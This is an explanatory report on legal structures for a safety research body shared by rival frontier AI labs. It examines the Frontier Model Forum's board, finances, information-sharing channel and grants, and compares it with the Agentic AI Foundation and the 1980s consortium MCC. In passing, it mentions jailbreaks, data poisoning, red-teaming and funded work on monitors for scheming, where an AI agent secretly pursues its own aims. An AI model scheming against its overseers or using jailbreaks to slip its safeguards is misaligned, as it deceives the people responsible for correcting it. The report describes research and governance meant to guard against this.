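# Legal forms for an AI safety research body shared by frontier labs

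## What is a jointly owned AI safety research body, and why does its legal form matter?

A jointly owned AI safety research body is an organisation that several competing AI companies create, fund and control together to do safety research for all of them. These companies are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety research aims to keep these models from doing serious harm. Examples include testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon and finding training methods that make a model act as its developers intend.

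The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Older precedents come from American computing and chip-making, where rival firms founded the research company MCC in 1982 and the consortium SEMATECH in 1987.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes the usual argument for cooperation, which is that labs racing for market share have a reason to skimp on safety, even if they would all prefer that none did. OpenAI now publicly makes a similar argument. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough".

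Labs that agree on this much can either sign a contract and stay entirely separate, or create a new legal entity, a shared body, to employ the staff and hold the money and results. The entity's legal form determines who can direct the researchers, who may profit from their work, and who has to keep paying once the labs lose interest.

### What labs could share

Felstead lists kinds of work labs could do together. They could write standard safety tests and run them on each other's models, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They could share reports of safety incidents and near-misses, training methods, and ways of measuring safety. They could pool computing power or build models together purely as test subjects. They could also set open technical standards and agree to pause development when a model crosses some danger threshold.

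Some kinds of safety work are less risky to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates the risks of joint work between hostile states, and most of its reasoning also applies to hostile companies. It rates joint evaluations as fairly low-risk, because they measure what a system can do and add little to its abilities. Tests in sensitive fields such as biological weapons or hacking are riskier, because the tests themselves contain specialist knowledge. It rates shared infrastructure as a moderate risk, because a partner could divert the computing power to other uses or plant a hidden backdoor. A shared body that only designs tests therefore needs much less protection against its own members than one that runs a shared computing cluster.

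### Research and rule-setting

Research and standards sit side by side on Felstead's list, but they need different things from an organisation.

Research can be useful even if only some labs join. If three of six labs pay for a study of how to detect deception in models, the study is useful to those three, and to everyone if they publish it. The work needs patience, scarce researchers, a lot of computing power and close access to models, sometimes before release. A project can fail even if nobody breaks a rule.

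A rule requiring tests before release achieves little if it doesn't cover the lab most likely to skip them. A rule-setting body therefore needs wide coverage, a way to detect breaches, a penalty, and an appeals process for companies that dispute its decisions. It also needs to be independent of the companies it judges. Engineers on loan from member labs are well suited to a research group, but they have a conflict of interest in a body that judges those labs.

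Most of the public discussion in 2026 concerned rule-setting. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour bodies that set standards, certify compliance and can limit access to systems they deem too dangerous. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is planned to set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce them.

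Model testing falls between the two kinds of work, because a test can be an experiment run to learn something or a check that a model must pass. According to 李's Chinese-language account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners had not decided whether the new authority should test models itself or leave that to others. The decision matters for legal form, because a body that runs tests needs laboratories and technical staff, while one that only writes standards can manage with a secretariat and committees.

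### The baseline: a contract and no entity

Labs can do much of this without a shared body. Under a contract, each company keeps its own staff, money and equipment and makes certain promises to the others.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both labs relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Each then published its own report, Anthropic's on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

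In the exercise's tests for hallucination (confident false statements), the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. Claude did worse than those two models on jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safeguards. But OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions, because each lab knew its own models better and had adapted its tests only slightly. Such caveats are normal in research, but a regulator that blocked a product on the same evidence would have trouble defending the decision. OpenAI also noted that more standardised testing software would make later rounds easier. Building and maintaining that software is a long-term job, and a one-off exchange makes nobody responsible for it.

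At about the same time, on 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said that OpenAI engineers had used its coding tool while preparing GPT-5, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI said that comparing rival models is standard practice in the industry. The cutoff affected a different OpenAI team from the one that ran the safety tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted that the company did not say whether OpenAI would qualify.

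So the dispute did not wreck the exercise, and both reports came out later that month. It does show how much a future round would depend on the continuing consent of a competitor. A longer collaboration would also run into several questions that a simple contract tends to leave open:

- **Who employs the staff?** Every researcher stays on the payroll of one lab, and a manager there can move them back to product work at any time.
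- **Who owns the results?** The labs can write a clause on this, but it will cover only the results they foresee. Where they have agreed nothing, US patent law lets each co-owner of a patent exploit the invention without asking the others or sharing the proceeds.
- **Who decides when plans change?** Nobody has authority over the project as a whole. If the original question turns out to be the wrong one, all the parties have to renegotiate, and a lab that has lost interest can simply let the agreement run out.

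Good lawyers can draft terms to deal with all of this, including a steering committee, a joint bank account and rules for leaving, but the labs will then have written most of an organisation's constitution without getting its legal protections. They may also have taken on a new risk, because US state law can treat firms that run a business together for profit as a general partnership, even if they didn't intend to form one. Each partner is then liable for the partnership's debts.

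Contracts do have one considerable advantage. Felstead thinks that direct dealings between labs allow deeper technical exchange and firmer commitments than an intermediary such as the Forum, which suits high-level principles, joint policy statements and some information-sharing. That is probably right for two labs working together for one summer. But contracts become harder to manage as more labs join, since six labs need fifteen agreements to deal with each other in pairs and only six if each signs with a shared body.

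### What incorporation adds

Incorporating the research body makes it a legal person, separate from the companies behind it. It can hire researchers, own patents, rent computing power, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its scientists work for a single employer, which owns their results and can license them to every member on the same terms.

The founders also get limited liability. If the body runs up debts or loses a lawsuit, they normally lose only what they have contributed or promised to contribute. But a lab remains liable for its own wrongdoing, and a court can hold the owners liable for the body's debts if they have abused its separate legal status.

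The board is a small group with the authority to run the body between meetings of its members. Directors owe their loyalty to the body, even if a lab chose them and still pays their salary. This causes strain when the lab's interests conflict with the body's.

The last advantage of a corporation is that it exists until somebody closes it, so it can sign a long lease and plan research over many years. MCC's first projects had time frames of six to ten years, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). But if the members stop paying, the research body will still be a legal person but will have no staff. A corporation also costs more to run than a contract and takes longer to set up and unwind.

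### Deciding, gaining and paying

An organisation's legal form determines who has the right to make decisions, who has the right to any surplus left after costs, and who must pay. A safety laboratory's surplus may never include much cash, but patents, licence fees, software and early access to results are all valuable to a competitor.

An ordinary company share combines two of these, a vote and a claim on profits. The duty to pay usually ends once the shareholder has paid for the share, unless the owners have agreed to capital calls, which are later demands for more money. In a nonprofit association, by contrast, a member can vote and must pay dues but has no claim on profits. A government charter can require companies to pay without giving them a vote.

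How the three fit together affects two kinds of bad behaviour. Free-riding is taking the benefit of shared work while contributing less than one's share. Partner opportunism is using a position inside the partnership to gain at the others' expense. Suppose the owners of a block of flats need a new roof. One owner free-rides by refusing to pay, knowing that the others will repair it anyway and his flat will stay dry. The owner of the top flat acts opportunistically by waiting until the scaffolding is up, then refusing to let the builders through unless her neighbours cover her part of the bill. Her tactic works because the others have already spent money they cannot get back.

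A lab free-rides when it keeps its best researchers in-house and reads what other labs' researchers have found. It acts opportunistically if it uses test access to copy a rival's methods, or threatens to leave halfway through a project that depends on its computing power. Anthropic made a related complaint about OpenAI in 2025, though it concerned commercial access and OpenAI did not accept the description. No legal form removes these temptations, but voting rules, payment terms and exit rules can make them easier or harder to act on.

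### Three forms

A **jointly owned subsidiary** is a company owned by two or more otherwise independent firms. It can be a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC), both of which protect their owners from the company's debts. A corporation has shares, directors and a fairly standard set of rules, while the owners of an LLC can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. MCC was a body of this general type, with 21 shareholders by the early 1990s, according to the National Academies.

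A **nonprofit industry association** is usually a membership corporation, which has no shares and whose members vote and pay dues. State law governs its corporate form, and federal law separately determines its tax status. Section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code exempts business leagues that serve the common interest of an industry. Section 501(c)(3) exempts charitable, educational and scientific organisations, which must serve public rather than private interests. Both kinds may run a surplus, but neither may distribute it as profit to insiders. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) funded by its members' fees. SEMATECH was also a nonprofit and received a large federal contribution.

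A **chartered body** gets its purpose and powers from a statute or another government act that creates or officially recognises the organisation and sets its terms. Lawyers also use "charter" for the founding document of any corporation, but that is not the sense meant here. "State-chartered" covers charters from a national government and from a single US state. The planners of the 2026 standards authority modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation in the strict sense because it works under a federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission. At state level, the California bill SB 813, which Lehane endorsed for OpenAI, would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.

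| Form | Who owns it | Who appoints the board | Who pays | Who can close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly owned subsidiary | The labs, through shares or LLC interests | The owners, by vote or through seats that their agreement reserves for them | The owners, plus any customers | The owners, by whatever majority their agreement requires |
| Nonprofit industry association | Nobody; members have votes but no claim on profits | Usually the members | Members, through dues; sometimes donors or government | Usually the board and members together |
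| Chartered body | Usually nobody, sometimes the government | Whoever the charter names: officials, members or a mixture | Taxpayers, members, or companies that the law obliges to pay | The government can repeal the charter or withdraw recognition |

The table shows typical arrangements, but real bodies mix them. FINRA, for example, is both a nonprofit membership corporation and a self-regulatory organisation. A 501(c)(6) association can own an LLC that does its laboratory work. If a government withdraws recognition from a private body, the corporation may well survive, but without the official powers that made its rules binding.

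## How is the Frontier Model Forum organised, and how much research can it do?

The Frontier Model Forum is a small nonprofit through which six AI companies agree on safety practices, exchange sensitive information and pay outside researchers. It has no laboratory. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was about $3 million, which covers an office, some staff and regular reports, but not large experiments on frontier models. Most research connected with the Forum happens inside the member companies or at the universities, firms and nonprofits that receive its grants.

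Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* page lists three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing the science of frontier AI safety and security, and helping industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe dangers to the public, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

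### Who can join

An applicant must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. For example, a model released in December 2026 must outperform the models that were already in wide use in December 2025, but it can lag behind newer ones. The Forum deliberately made the definition loose to bring in more companies that could contribute.

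The remaining conditions on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page mostly concern safety. Applicants must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must show that they review the safety of each model throughout its life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release. They must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties, and they have to take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund it for at least three years.

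The membership test mainly checks whether a company has the right processes. A lab whose safety reviews could stop a release meets the condition even if those reviews have never stopped one. Several companies outside the Forum would probably qualify if the test covered only performance. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and all Chinese labs are outside the Forum. Their absence matters less for research than it would for setting rules.

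### The board

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with one class of voting members, and each member company appoints one director. These details come from its first Form 990, the annual return that most US tax-exempt organisations file and must make public. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024 and is available on Siviq, a website that republishes such filings.

The return lists five voting directors: four people from the founding companies and the executive director, Chris Meserole. The members appoint the board from their own staff, but the Forum reported four of the five directors as independent because the tax form uses the word narrowly, roughly for a director whom the organisation neither pays nor does significant business with. None of the five is independent in the usual sense of having no material tie to any company behind the body.

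The Forum also answered "no" to the form's question about whether any governance decisions need members' approval. The companies therefore have no reserved matters, which are decisions the board cannot take without their consent. They may not have felt the need for any, with one of their own people already on the board.

By December 2025 the board had six company representatives, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They were Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and a director for AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services. At least five of the six therefore work in policy, public affairs or governance. People in such jobs are well placed to negotiate common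 wording for a safety standard, but the board would need scientific advice to choose between projects if the Forum ran a research programme.

The Frontier Model Forum seems never to have set up the outside advisory board its founders promised. In the launch text, *Our purpose*, they said they would set it up "over the coming months" to help guide strategy and priorities, with members from a range of backgrounds. More than a year later, in September 2024, *Our mission* still described the board in the future tense, as a group of leaders from fields including academia and civil society who would inform the Forum's work. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence from the page, and its annual report names no advisers.

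### Money and staff

In its first financial year, the Forum took in $2,001,096, including $2,000,000 in membership dues, and spent $1,026,420. It kept the rest, almost half its income, as a reserve.

| Spending, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Executive director's pay | $288,172 |
| Legal fees | $202,278 |
| Advertising | $165,105 |
| Other salaries and wages | $80,833 |
| Other outside services | $77,864 |
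| Travel | $73,882 |
| Rent, payroll tax, IT, accounting and the rest | $138,286 |
| Grants | $0 |

This is the budget of a secretariat that was still starting up. The Forum spent two and a half times as much on lawyers as on all the staff below the executive director. It reported one employee on the return, but that box covers calendar year 2023. Meserole started that October, and the next employee started in March 2024.

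The Forum's annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The first figure matches the tax return, so the Forum's 2024 financial year probably ended in June 2024. In each of the two years, 55% to 61% of spending went to programmes and 35% to 42% to administration. If the Forum spent all of its 2025 revenue, it spent at most about $1.8 million on programmes that year.

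A flat fee of $500,000 per company per year would fit both the $2 million with four founders and the $3 million with six members. The June 2024 accounts also show exactly $500,000 owed to the Forum, which could be one member's unpaid dues. The flat fee is only an inference, but if it is right, Google pays the same as Anthropic despite being much larger.

For comparison, OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to press reports. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the Forum's annual revenue roughly every two hours. Most of that money goes on building more capable models, but if only 1% went on safety research, OpenAI would still have spent more than twenty times the Forum's annual revenue on safety in six months.

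The Forum's accounts leave out the large contribution made by member companies' staff. When a biosecurity specialist spends a week on a Forum paper, for example, their employer pays their salary and nothing appears in the Forum's budget. The Forum can therefore draw on more expertise than $3 million could buy, but each specialist's manager decides how much time they can spare.

### Reports and shared methods

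The Forum has five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear, the security of AI systems, and frontier frameworks. A frontier framework is a company's written plan for measuring dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eighteen issue briefs, the first from October 2023 and the latest from July 2026. It also lists five longer technical reports, one research update on nuclear security, and five formal comments on US government plans. The technical reports cover how to assess a model's capabilities, where to set thresholds, which safeguards to use, how to involve outside assessors, and how to manage advanced cyber risks.

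The biology workstream is an example of how the Forum produces these papers. The Forum held regular meetings where specialists from inside and outside the member companies discussed threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Three briefs drew on those discussions. One classified the available biological safety tests. Another set out which test results labs should publish, which they should show only to trusted experts, and which they should keep private. The third described an emerging agreement among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

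This work is useful and would be hard for one lab to do alone, because describing industry practice requires information from the whole industry. But it mainly produces agreed terms and methods rather than new experimental results.

In November 2026 the Forum published something closer to a technical tool, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework rates how dangerous a jailbreak is when the user wants help with hacking. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores place the jailbreak in a tier, so a company can fix the worst ones first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

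The framework is still a first version, and the Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The rating scale will have little value until someone has shown that different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which the Forum also plans to test.

### The private information channel

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, working out its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers had taken about a year. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

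- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking skill, or the ability of a model to act on its own

The Forum reported in a February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the channel to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could as easily come from a legitimate researcher as from an attacker. It wanted to try sharing with companies outside the Forum next, starting with other frontier labs.

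The update doesn't list the number of items shared or the companies that supplied them. The Forum has good security reasons for withholding these details, but without them an outsider can't tell whether six companies contribute or two supply most of the items.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's clearest contribution to original research is the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. The fund's money has come from the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the total as more than $10 million, and the annual report gives it as $12 million.

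The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour in models. The second round, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Grants averaged about $330,000 in the first round and $475,000 in the second, enough to fund a small team for a year or two.

One grantee, the nonprofit SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with text and images that tests whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Developers can use it to check whether a new model would be of real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Another grantee, the firm Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. As of December 2025, the firm had not released them, pending a review of whether the prompts themselves would reveal dangerous knowledge. The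 second round also funded Apollo Research to build monitors that look for scheming, where an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims, and the University of Illinois to assess the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer.

At first, the companies had little direct control over who received money from the AI Safety Fund. In October 2023, the Forum planned for the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, to administer the fund with an advisory committee of independent experts (*Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). The Forum still described Meridian as the fund's independent administrator in April 2024 (*AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). This separation explains why the Forum reported no grants in its first tax return.

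In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over direct management of the AI Safety Fund. The fund's second round had opened in late 2024, so applicants waited about a year for the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the 11 winners were chosen from more than 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process". It doesn't identify the reviewers or mention an advisory committee.

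This is a weak point because some of the grants pay for tests of the members' own products, and the organisation that now manages the money has a board drawn largely from those companies. There is no evidence that the companies have steered grants away from awkward subjects, and one project is on scheming, which is an awkward subject for them. But the Forum could easily settle the question by naming the reviewers and publishing its conflict-of-interest rules.

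The fund may also be running low. The two rounds used about $9.2 million, so less than $3 million can remain before administrative costs are deducted. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

### What the legal form makes easy and hard

An association without shares is quick to found. The Forum had an executive director three months after its launch. It could also take in new members, such as Amazon and Meta, without much trouble because it had no shares to value or sell. In a jointly owned company, the founders and newcomers would have had to agree on a price for the work already done, and the founders would have had to accept smaller stakes.

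Later agreements took longer to reach. The founders gave the Forum its mandate to arrange information-sharing in July 2023, but the members didn't sign the agreement until twenty months later. With a simple legal form, six companies' lawyers still have to agree on what their clients can safely tell a rival.

The form also gives members little reason to stay in the Forum. A company that leaves loses its board seat and its access to the private channel, but it has no investment to write off and no share in valuable patents to give up. The promise to pay for three years helps a little, but if the fee really is $500,000, the total is $1.5 million, a negligible sum for any of these companies.

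A member can also stay, pay its dues and contribute almost nothing else. Such free-riding is hard to see from outside. When the Forum published its jailbreak framework, it quoted approving statements from executives at all of its six members except Meta. Meta's press office may simply have been slow, but the public has no better way to judge what each company contributes.

A board made up of the members' own people is good at finding projects that all six companies want, but it is badly placed to begin one that a member would dislike, such as a public ranking of safeguards or an investigation of an accident at a named lab. Judging by the titles, the Forum's publications list includes neither. This limit may also explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to create a new body when they began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI in 2026, although all three were already members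 of the Forum.

### The case for staying light

However, a body with few powers may be better for sharing information. A lab that reports a new jailbreak to its rivals is admitting a flaw in its own product. It will do so more readily if the body receiving the report can't fine it, withdraw a certificate or pass the details to a regulator. Speed matters too, because a warning is most useful before attackers have learned the technique.

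Meserole (2026) made a version of this case in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a US House subcommittee in June. He advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. Meserole has an interest in this conclusion. He had also said he would not advocate specific policy measures, in line with the Forum's policy against lobbying, but his advice comes close to doing so. He acknowledged that the present arrangement has a problem, since companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share.

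The argument is strongest for attacks from outside, where every member gains from an early warning. It is much weaker for a lab's own mistakes, because a company whose testing reveals a serious failure gains little by telling five competitors, and a voluntary agreement lets it keep quiet. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) partly accepted this distinction in a May issue brief, which treated information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools with different purposes. The Forum warned that a mechanism that tries to combine them can end up too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. On that view, the Forum can remain a light body for voluntary exchange while another organisation receives the reports that companies would rather not make.

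None of this shows that the same form would suit research. A jailbreak warning can be useful within hours and costs little to send, but a research programme has to keep the same people and a reliable budget for years.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Another industry association, the Agentic AI Foundation, has grown in a very different way. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block launched it in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. The association develops open standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software and data on someone's behalf. Common standards let agents from different companies work with the same tools and with each other.

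The foundation had 305 member organisations by 22 October 2026, in tiers that include Gold, Silver and Associate, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). In such foundations, a higher tier usually costs more and gives a member more influence over the governing board, so hundreds of organisations can join without each needing a seat. In the latest quarter the foundation added 33 Silver members, 18 Associates and seven Gold members, among them the Chinese company Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. One of the new Associates was NIST, the US government's standards institute.

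Wide membership suits this work because an open standard contains no secrets and becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it. The Forum could raise more money with a similar tier system, but its members would share less through its private channel. A lab may be willing to share details of an unrepaired flaw with five companies it knows well, but it is unlikely to share them with 304.

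## How did MCC work as a for-profit company owned by rivals?

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a for-profit research company in Austin, Texas. About twenty American computer, chip and aerospace firms owned it in equal shares. At its peak it took in about $70 million a year and employed more than 400 people, so unlike the Frontier Model Forum, it was a real laboratory. Some of its research was good, but the owners used little of it, and from the late 1980s they cut their funding. MCC turned to government grants and start-up companies, lost a large lawsuit, and closed in 2000.

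MCC is one of the best available tests of a laboratory owned by competitors, but it is only one case, and several of its problems had little to do with its legal form.

### Why the firms founded it

William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, proposed MCC in 1982. Japanese companies and their government were starting work on a "fifth-generation" computer that would imitate human reasoning, and Norris argued that American firms had to pool their research to keep up. Ten firms founded the company, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices. According to the IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a summary of David Gibson and Everett Rogers's history of MCC, MCC was the first American research consortium to operate for profit. Congress loosened antitrust law for joint research ventures in 1984.

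Clifford reported in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer* in January 1984 that industry leaders IBM, AT&T, Intel and Texas Instruments had not joined MCC, and that IBM and AT&T had shown no interest. IBM reportedly feared another antitrust case, but Clifford thought it more likely that IBM stayed out because it had more trade secrets to lose than it could hope to gain. IBM's electronics sales were nearly $29 billion, compared with $32 billion for the 13 early members combined. An AI lab with a clear lead over its rivals would have the same reason to stay out of a shared laboratory.

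### What a share bought

Each founder paid a one-time fee of $500,000 for its share. MCC later raised the fee to $1 million and then cut it to $250,000, according to a history of the company in Texas Monthly. According to Lundstrom's *An overview of MCC and its Research*, every owner held one share and appointed one director, so a small chip firm had the same vote as Boeing. MCC's chief executive chaired the board. A separate technical advisory board, with one senior scientist or engineer from each owner, reviewed progress and suggested new programmes. The Forum's board, which is made up of policy staff, has no comparable group to advise it.

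A share alone gave its owner no right to use the research. MCC divided its work into programmes, and each owner had to join at least one and pay part of its cost. The owners began with 19 possible programmes and chose the four with the most support:

- packaging, meaning the ways of housing and connecting chips (6 years)
- software technology (7 to 8 years)
- computer-aided design of chips (8 years)
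- advanced computer architecture, including artificial intelligence (10 years)

Firms that paid for a programme received paid-up licences, which let them use its technology without further fees. They also sat on the programme's technical board, which monitored the work and recommended its future direction. MCC's other owners learned only in general terms what the programme was doing. MCC also fitted its lifts with card-key locks to keep people off certain floors.

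These rules stopped one kind of free-riding, because a firm that didn't pay for a programme got no licence to its results. That worked for commercial research, where each firm wanted an advantage over those that hadn't paid. The same rules would suit safety research much less well, because the labs that pay for a safety method benefit if their rivals use it too.

Companies that didn't want a share could become associates:

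| | Shareholder | Associate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of joining | $500,000 once; later $1 million, then $250,000 | $25,000 a year |
| Seat on the main board | One | None |
| Access to research programmes | At least one, at extra cost | None at first; from 1988, any programme, at extra cost |
| Say over the research | The whole company's policy, and the programmes it paid for | Only the projects it paid for |
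| Royalties when MCC licensed technology to outsiders | A share | None |

MCC opened its programmes to associates because it needed money. After that, a firm that wanted only one programme's results had little reason to buy a share. IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments all eventually became associates, which let them see at little cost what their competitors were working on.

### How owners stayed and paid less

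The shares raised very little. Twenty owners paying $500,000 each would have contributed $10 million, or about two months' income at MCC's peak. The University of Texas and private contractors agreed to put up a $22 million building, which MCC would rent for $1 a year. But in the early years, programme subscriptions had to cover almost all the running costs.

The earliest budget figure comes from *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985), a study for the US Congress. Some of the figures below are budgets and others are revenue, so they are only roughly comparable.

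| Period | Annual money | From government | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1980s | $50–60 million | None | Office of Technology Assessment; Texas Monthly |
| Peak | About $70 million | Little or none | Texas Monthly |
| Early 1990s | About $55 million | Very little | National Academies |
| About 1994 | About $40 million | Almost 40% | Texas Monthly |

By the last row's figures, government supplied about $16 million and private companies about $24 million. That fits *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, in which Werner (1994), a former manager, reported that private support had fallen to less than half its peak of more than $60 million, while government money had risen from nothing to more than $10 million.

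The number of owners hardly changed in that time. MCC had 20 in the mid-1980s, 21 in the early 1990s and about 20 in 1994. Membership lists show that 14 of the 20 early owners were still there in the early 1990s. Private funding per owner therefore fell from roughly $3 million to about $1.2 million, though the true figures are a little lower because associates supplied some of the money.

Under the subscription system, an owner that paid for three programmes could easily drop two of them and keep its share, its director and its claim on royalties. Its vote still counted as much as that of a firm paying for all four. Withdrawals also gave the remaining firms a reason to leave. Suppose six owners split a $12 million programme equally and two drop out. The other four must then pay $3 million each instead of $2 million, or accept a programme a third smaller.

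Subscriptions also showed MCC's managers which work the owners valued. A single compulsory fee would have hidden that information and might have kept a useless programme running for years. But the research plans ran for six to ten years, and the owners lost patience sooner. Werner dates their first serious doubts about the return on their money to 1987–88, when even the shortest programme had years left to run.

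Government money filled part of the gap. In 1991 MCC began managing a group of nine small makers of flat-panel displays, which had just won a $7.5 million federal grant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1991). That year MCC also won $10.3 million from the Commerce Department to develop holographic data storage, which uses laser light to record data throughout a crystal. The companies involved had to add at least $12.6 million, as IndustryWeek's *Tamarack Storage Devices Inc.Austin Tx* reported. This money kept researchers employed, but it also tied more of MCC's work to what a federal agency would support.

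### Why the best researchers stayed at home

The founders had worried from the start about getting the research from Austin into their own products. They planned to lend employees to MCC for a few years at a time. These assignees would do the research, then return to their companies and explain it to their colleagues.

The founders expected only about a quarter of MCC's professional staff to come from outside the member companies. By the time of the Office of Technology Assessment study, MCC had hired 60% from outside. Gibson and Rogers give figures for 1986 that imply an outside share of about 85%. Bobby Inman, the former director of the National Security Agency who was MCC's first chief executive, later put the outside share of researchers at 90%. These counts may cover different groups of staff, but all are far higher than the founders planned.

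MCC's owners repeatedly offered Inman employees they could spare, and he deliberately turned them down. He told Texas Monthly that a laboratory that depends on such offers is "not likely to get the talent".

Each owner had a sensible reason to keep its best researchers. A firm that sent its best chip designer to Austin lost that person's work for several years and shared the benefit with every other firm in the programme. It could send someone mediocre instead and still receive the full licence. MCC required each participant to supply at least one researcher, either as an assignee or as a liaison who kept in touch with the work, but it couldn't make a company send its best. AI labs would have at least as strong an incentive to hold back their best people, because they compete fiercely for a small number of top researchers.

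Hiring from outside gave MCC a strong staff but left it without the people who were supposed to take the results back to the owners. MCC sent reports instead, and Inman found that the companies weren't reading them. Gibson described a company that had paid millions to join but would not pay for an interested employee to travel from Dallas to Austin for two days. Some of the reviewers the owners sent were researchers themselves and saw MCC as a rival for their budgets. Laszlo Belady, who ran the software programme, imagined one of these reviewers wondering why he hadn't been given the money instead.

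Competition among the owners also made it harder for MCC's researchers to produce something useful. They needed to know about the problems each company was having with its products, but Werner, who ran technology transfer for the chip-design programme, said the companies were reluctant to describe them in detail because a competitor might find out. AI labs would have the same difficulty. A shared team can hardly study how a model came to deceive its users if the lab won't explain how it trained the model.

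### Honeywell's complaint, and the reply

Honeywell vice president Leonard Weisberg told Texas Monthly that his company, one of the founding firms, had spent more than $16 million in the early years "and didn't get anything for it". He blamed bad management. At meetings he would ask what the researchers expected to have by the end of the year, and nobody could tell him.

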